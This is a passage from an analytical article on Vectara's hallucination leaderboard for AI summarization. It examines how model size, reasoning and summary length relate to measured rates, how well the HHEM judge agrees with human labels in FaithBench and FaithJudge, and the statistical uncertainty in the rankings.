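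Reasoning models seem to do worse on the new dataset. When Vectara introduced it in November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Mistral Large and IBM's Granite 4 were among the models near the top of the ranking. The ofox.ai guide concludes that more reasoning means more hallucination and that "smaller and dumber is often better" for short summaries.

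The second half of that is a fair reading of the table, but the first half assumes a cause. By late 2025 nearly every flagship was a reasoning model, so comparing reasoning models with the rest also means comparing flagships with cheaper or older models, which differ in size, training and writing style. The new prompt may matter too, because it forbids inference, and a model trained to work things out could be more likely to break that rule than a model that mostly rephrases. This is a guess, but Vectara could easily test it by running one model on the new articles with its reasoning on and then off, under the same length limit. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 offer this comparison only for the original, mostly short documents.

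Reasoning models can also rank ahead when a different judge is used. Vectara's second leaderboard uses a language model as the judge and shows it examples annotated by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates on that leaderboard of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for R1-0528, both well below GPT-4o's 15.85%.

### Model size

*Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, an Intel article that first appeared on Vectara's site, promotes a partnership between the two companies. Its main example is Intel's Neural Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters. Under HHEM-1.0, Neural Chat had a hallucination rate of 2.8%, against 3.0% for GPT-4, which outsiders have estimated at 1.8 trillion parameters. That lead amounts to about two summaries, and under HHEM-2.1 GPT-4 was ahead, with 1.8% to Neural Chat's 2.6%. The article's broader point still holds, because a far smaller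 model came close to GPT-4 under both versions of HHEM.

Families of models that a developer released in several sizes give a better test. Alibaba's two Qwen families, on the original dataset, show quite different patterns:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 (thinking off) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 or 0.6 billion | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 or 1.7 billion | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| 3 or 4 billion | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| 7 or 8 billion | 2.8% | 3.0% |
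| 14 billion | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 32 billion | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 72 billion | 4.3% | none |

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the hallucination rate drops sharply as model size increases up to 7 billion parameters, but larger models do no better. Summary length can't explain the drop, because the average stays between 68 and 80 words across the family. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, does well and even beats the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though only by about six summaries.

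Other families fall in between. The hallucination rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 fell slowly with size, from 5.4% at 8 billion parameters to 3.9% at 405 billion. Google's Gemma 3 went from 5.3% at 1 billion to 2.8% at 12 billion, but did not improve beyond that size. Short summaries of short documents seem to need only modest capability, and beyond that point training matters more than size. The threshold could be higher for the new articles, which are harder, but it can't be very high, because Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B were in the top ten in May 2026.

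### Summary length

A longer summary has more places to go wrong. Suppose that each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, independently of the others. A summary of *n* sentences then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, a four-sentence summary fails 3.9% of the time and a nine-sentence summary 8.6%. A model can more than double its hallucination rate by writing longer summaries, even if its error rate per sentence stays the same.

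The August 2025 table partly supports this. The median hallucination rate was 4.5% across all models, but about 8.7% among the 18 whose summaries averaged more than 100 words. None of those 18 had a rate below 3.3%. Anthropic's models tend to write longer summaries. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 107 words and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 116, compared with 65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a rate of 0.7%. Some of the gap between Anthropic and Google may therefore come from the length of their summaries.

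Summary length leaves much of the variation in hallucination rates unexplained, though. The two models with the shortest summaries, Google's Flan-T5 (21 words) and Apple's OpenELM (47 words), had rates of 18.3% and 24.8%. R1-0528 wrote almost twice as much as the first R1 and hallucinated about half as often. GPT-5's summaries were longer at high effort than at minimal effort.

Finix is another exception. In the August 2025 table, its summaries were the longest among the ten best models, averaging 87 words, or roughly four or five sentences, and only 0.6% of them failed. By the formula above, that is an error in about one sentence in 700. Its low failure rate clearly doesn't come from writing only a cautious line or two. Finix might be staying very close to the wording of the source, which the scoring rewards, but the table doesn't measure copying. Vectara could test the effects of both length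 and copying by calculating a hallucination rate per sentence and a measure of overlap with the source from the summaries it already has.

### Results by type of article

Vectara also broke down the November 2025 results by article type. Every model in its comparison had a higher hallucination rate on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that rates generally rose as the articles got longer. Some domains were harder than others on average, though not every model followed this pattern.

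The test's design partly explains the trend with length. The prompt caps a summary at 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more sentences that could contain a mistake. Complexity and domain are also hard to separate from length, because a technical manual or a legal text is likely to be both harder and longer than a news story. Vectara reported each breakdown separately, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

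For someone choosing a model, these breakdowns can matter more than the overall rate, which is an average over Vectara's mix of articles. That mix has about as many simple articles as complex ones, so a model that failed on 5% of the simple ones and 15% of the complex ones would be listed at about 10%. A newsroom summarizing its own stories might see a rate closer to 5%, and a chip maker summarizing its reference manuals might see one closer to 15%.

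## How well the automatic judge agrees with human readers

Every hallucination rate on the leaderboard is calculated from HHEM's verdicts, so its value depends on how often a careful reader would agree with them. In the most direct check, researchers tested HHEM on 750 summaries that people had labeled by hand. The versions available by early 2025 did little better than chance. But the researchers had deliberately picked summaries that are hard to judge, so HHEM was almost certainly more accurate on the leaderboard as a whole.

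### FaithBench and its human labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its summaries from the leaderboard's original dataset. The team, from Vectara and several universities, chose ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest in each family's latest generation, because people use the cheap models most.

The team ran five detectors to find hard cases: True-NLI and TrueTeacher from Google, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 acting as judges. They kept 115 passages on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages cluttered with captions or advertisements, and sports reports whose vocabulary the annotators didn't know. That left 75 passages with ten summaries each.

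Eleven people did the labeling, roughly half of them graduate students and half machine-learning engineers. Most were specialists in detecting hallucinations. At least two read each summary, and usually three. They marked every suspect phrase, gave a reason, and chose one of three labels:

- unwanted: the passage contradicts the statement, or the passage doesn't support it and it isn't true either
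- benign: the statement is clearly a hallucination, but a reader would accept it, as with most of those that Vectara's reviewers found in DeepSeek-R1's summaries
- questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination

A summary with no marked phrases counts as consistent, and any other summary takes its worst label. The results for the ten models were:

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
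|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 69.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Command R | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 85.3% |

These rates describe disputed passages only. GPT-4o's rate on the whole original dataset was 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third if only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if all three labels do, because 21.3% of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. Vectara's leaderboard counts benign additions as hallucinations, which puts a model with Claude's habits at a disadvantage. (The paper's introduction still ranks Gemini 1.5 Flash above the larger Llama model, in a sentence unchanged since the October 2024 preprint.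 The published table has Llama ahead on every count.)

Even these readers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones and 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate category. Before the readers discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, so no detector could match these labels perfectly.

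Bao and colleagues then compared the detectors with the human labels. HHEM-2.1, the commercial judge behind the leaderboard at the time, had a balanced accuracy of 55.3%. HHEM-2.1-Open had 52.0% and HHEM-1.0 had 48.7%, while random guessing would give 50%. The best detector, RAGAS, reached only 62.3% using GPT-4o to check each summary claim by claim.

The paper also reports an F1 score for each detector, which weights the two kinds of error differently. Together, HHEM-2.1's two scores imply that on these passages it missed about 83% of the summaries with unwanted or questionable content and wrongly flagged only about 7% of the rest.

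### Why disputed summaries make a detector look worse

When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are on other summaries. A test made up of such splits will therefore produce scores near 50%. This directly affects HHEM-2.1-Open, which was one of the five. The commercial version wasn't, but it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

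Accuracy on ordinary summaries can be much higher. If a detector is right on 55% of disputed summaries and 95% of the others, and a tenth of all summaries are disputed, its overall accuracy is 91%. The 95% is an assumption, because FaithBench has no human labels for summaries that all five detectors pass, and all five may have missed the same hallucination.

Results fall in between on summaries that were not filtered for disagreement. Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open on three such sets and measured a balanced accuracy of 64% to 77%. GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, scored between 80% and 85% on the same sets. HHEM-2.1-Open is far smaller than GPT-4o, and it beat several detectors larger than itself.

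Vectara's review of DeepSeek's models also suggests that HHEM misses hallucinations. The review covered two summaries of each of 50 documents, and HHEM had flagged 50 of the 100 summaries, one per document. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 65, so HHEM had missed at least 15.

### FaithJudge: a judge that sees human examples

Tamber and colleagues responded to these weaknesses with FaithJudge, which gives a large language model the human annotations as a guide. It works like this:

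1. Start with a FaithBench article that already has ten annotated summaries.
2. Have the model under test summarize the same article.
3. Show the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, the annotated summaries, including each marked phrase, its label and the related part of the source.
4. Ask the judge whether the new summary contains a hallucination.
5. Repeat this for every article and count the summaries that fail.

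The examples help because models tend to make mistakes about the same parts of an article. If three earlier summaries confused two people with similar jobs, the judge can check the next one for the same mistake.

The researchers tested FaithJudge by having it assess each FaithBench summary with only the other nine summaries of the same article as examples. They included only summaries that most annotators had labelled unwanted or consistent. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 84.0%, against 52.6% for HHEM-2.1-Open. It correctly flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and judged 176 of 203 consistent ones to be consistent. Without the annotated examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8%, so the human labels raised balanced accuracy by about 15 points.

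HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 66.7% when another model first split each summary into separate claims. This suggests that the judge misses some errors when it scores a whole summary at once, as it does on the leaderboard. But splitting the summaries lowered its accuracy on two of the other three collections.

The researchers also compared FaithJudge's and the Vectara leaderboard's rankings of ten models with the ranking from human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the wrong order and Vectara's leaderboard put 16. A random ranking would get about half wrong.

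The count of 16 reversed pairs may overstate HHEM's errors. If the leaderboard's order came from its full dataset, some of the mismatch would reflect real differences between disputed articles and ordinary ones. *FaithBench* also includes a ranking from Vectara's leaderboard, which reverses only five pairs. The two papers' rankings seem to come from different versions of the table. *FaithBench* lists Llama 3.1 8B above Qwen2.5 7B, whereas the August 2025 table had Qwen well ahead, with a hallucination rate of 2.8% against Llama's 5.4%.

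FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which adds 439 items from RAGTruth to 72 FaithBench articles. The RAGTruth items cover news summaries, question answering, and writing a description of a business from structured data. These are its results for six models, next to their rates on Vectara's main leaderboard in August 2025:

| Model | HHEM-2.1, original dataset | FaithJudge, all tasks | FaithJudge, FaithBench articles only |
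|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10.18% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.52% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 14.87% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.85% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.05% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 28.38% | 44.4% |

The models rank in a similar order, but their hallucination rates are far higher, partly because the researchers dropped RAGTruth items on which no model had hallucinated and FaithJudge counts invalid responses as hallucinations. The mix of tasks also affects the rates. More than half of Llama 3.1 8B's failures came from the business descriptions, while on the FaithBench articles it did exactly as well as GPT-3.5.

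Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same hallucination rate under HHEM-2.1, at 4.3% and 4.4%. In the later results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, Qwen's rate was 20.74%, almost five percentage points higher than Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate on the poster, at 6.26%.

FaithJudge can't easily replace HHEM on the main leaderboard because people must first annotate several summaries of every article. That would be a huge job for 7,700 articles, some of them thousands of words long. FaithJudge also misses nearly a fifth of unwanted hallucinations.

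### How judge errors distort a low rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries it catches, and its specificity is the share of faithful summaries it passes. Together with a model's true hallucination rate, they determine the rate that appears in the table:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Nobody has published HHEM's error rates on the leaderboard's own articles, but a hypothetical judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity illustrates how errors can affect the published rates. For a model that hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, this judge would correctly flag 1.6% of all summaries and wrongly flag another 1.96%, so the table would show about 3.6%. For a model that hallucinates half as often, the table would show about 2.8%, which is only about a fifth lower. In both cases, most of the flags would be false alarms.

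On the original dataset, HHEM-2.1 almost certainly flagged fewer than 2% of faithful summaries by mistake, at least for the top models, because Finix's measured hallucination rate was only 0.6%. That rate could still be too low if the judge missed hallucinations. If HHEM-2.1 raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of Finix's hallucinated summaries, the true rate would be 1.5%.

If a judge has the same error rates for every model, it shrinks the gaps between them but keeps their order. If its errors depend on a model's writing style, the order can change too. Suppose specificity is 99% for the model with the 2% true hallucination rate and stays at 98% for the one with the 1% rate. The table would then show about 2.6% and 2.8%, and the worse model would rank higher. This concern is realistic because the switch to HHEM-2.1 affected GPT-4 and Claude 2 so differently.

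Vectara could estimate the size of the problem by having people label a random sample of flagged and passed summaries for a few models. It could then use the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and solve the formula for the true rate.

### When one summary decides a rank

Chance adds an error of its own. On 831 documents, one summary is worth 0.12 percentage points, so rates of 0.7% and 0.8% correspond to six and seven hallucinated summaries. On 1,006 documents, which Vectara was probably using by August 2025, they correspond to seven and eight. The 95% margin of error is approximately

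1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of documents. For a rate of 0.75% on 831 documents, this gives about 0.6 points either way, six times the gap between the two models.

A direct comparison between two models can be somewhat more precise because they summarize the same documents. Only documents on which one model fails and the other passes affect it. If one model fails on seven documents and the other on eight, with no overlap, those 15 documents are split as evenly as possible, and chance could easily explain the difference. Compared with a model that had seven failures, another model would need about 18, or 1.8% of the 1,006 documents, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

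News coverage tends to ignore this. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported in October 2025 that the model was second in the world, behind Finix at 0.6%, although their scores differed by one summary.

With more than 7,700 articles in the new dataset, a single summary changes a model's score by only about 0.013 points, and chance matters much less. But adding articles doesn't reduce the judge's errors, so those errors are now probably the larger source of uncertainty in most comparisons.

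### Objections to the judge and Vectara's interest in it

Lech Mazur, who publishes a separate benchmark for made-up answers, objects to having a model evaluate document summaries, as a popular leaderboard on GitHub, evidently Vectara's, does. Mazur reports that this led to "a very high error rate and different rankings". DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on Mazur's benchmark but worse on Vectara's.

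FaithBench's findings on disputed summaries fit the complaint about errors. The different rankings are weaker evidence, because Mazur's benchmark has models answer questions, and a model can do that well while still adding details to its summaries. Human labels test the judge better, and they support the milder criticism that HHEM misses many hallucinations but still ranks most pairs of models correctly.

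Since the launch, Vectara has argued for an automatic judge on the grounds that its results are repeatable. It also argues for using a small classifier instead of a large language model, because language models are slow and expensive as judges and having one grade the output of a similar one risks an "echo chamber" effect.

Speed and low cost are real advantages when each model has thousands of articles to summarize. A small test by Tamber and colleagues, in which three language models judged one another's responses and their own, found no echo chamber. No model ranked itself higher than either of the others did. Gemini 2.0 Flash put o3-mini first and itself second, while the other two put Gemini first.

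The rates depended heavily on the judge, though. Out of 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini itself flagged 31 as hallucinated, o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71.

Vectara has a commercial interest in HHEM because it sells the stronger versions as part of its platform and advertises them on the leaderboard. It has promoted HHEM-2.1 as better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, but FaithBench gives that claim little support. HHEM-2.1's balanced accuracy there was 55.3%, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt and 53.6% with a longer one.

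This interest is a reason to want outside tests of HHEM, but it doesn't show that Vectara has skewed the rankings. The company gains if people trust its detector, whichever outside model comes first. Its researchers helped write *FaithBench* and the FaithJudge paper, which report HHEM's failures in detail. The bigger problem is that nearly all the evidence on HHEM's accuracy comes from Vectara or its collaborators. Neither paper tested HHEM-2.3, the version used to score the table in May 2026.

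### Wrong answers from memory

A perfect judge would still measure only one kind of hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures another. It asks factual questions without supplying a document, and it penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

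This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, has the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), at 4%, but that doesn't mean it knows the most. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Argon isn't among the top three models on this score, the lowest of which scored 46. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left most of the others unanswered.

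Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all the questions correctly. Its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. It answered more questions correctly than Argon, but was far more likely to guess when it didn't have the correct answer.

Neither result predicts how a model will do on Vectara's test, where the document supplies the facts and the model must not add to them. A model that declines questions it can't answer may still add a true but unsupported detail to a summary, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show. That detail is a hallucination on Vectara's leaderboard, but it would be correct as an answer to a question on AA-Omniscience.
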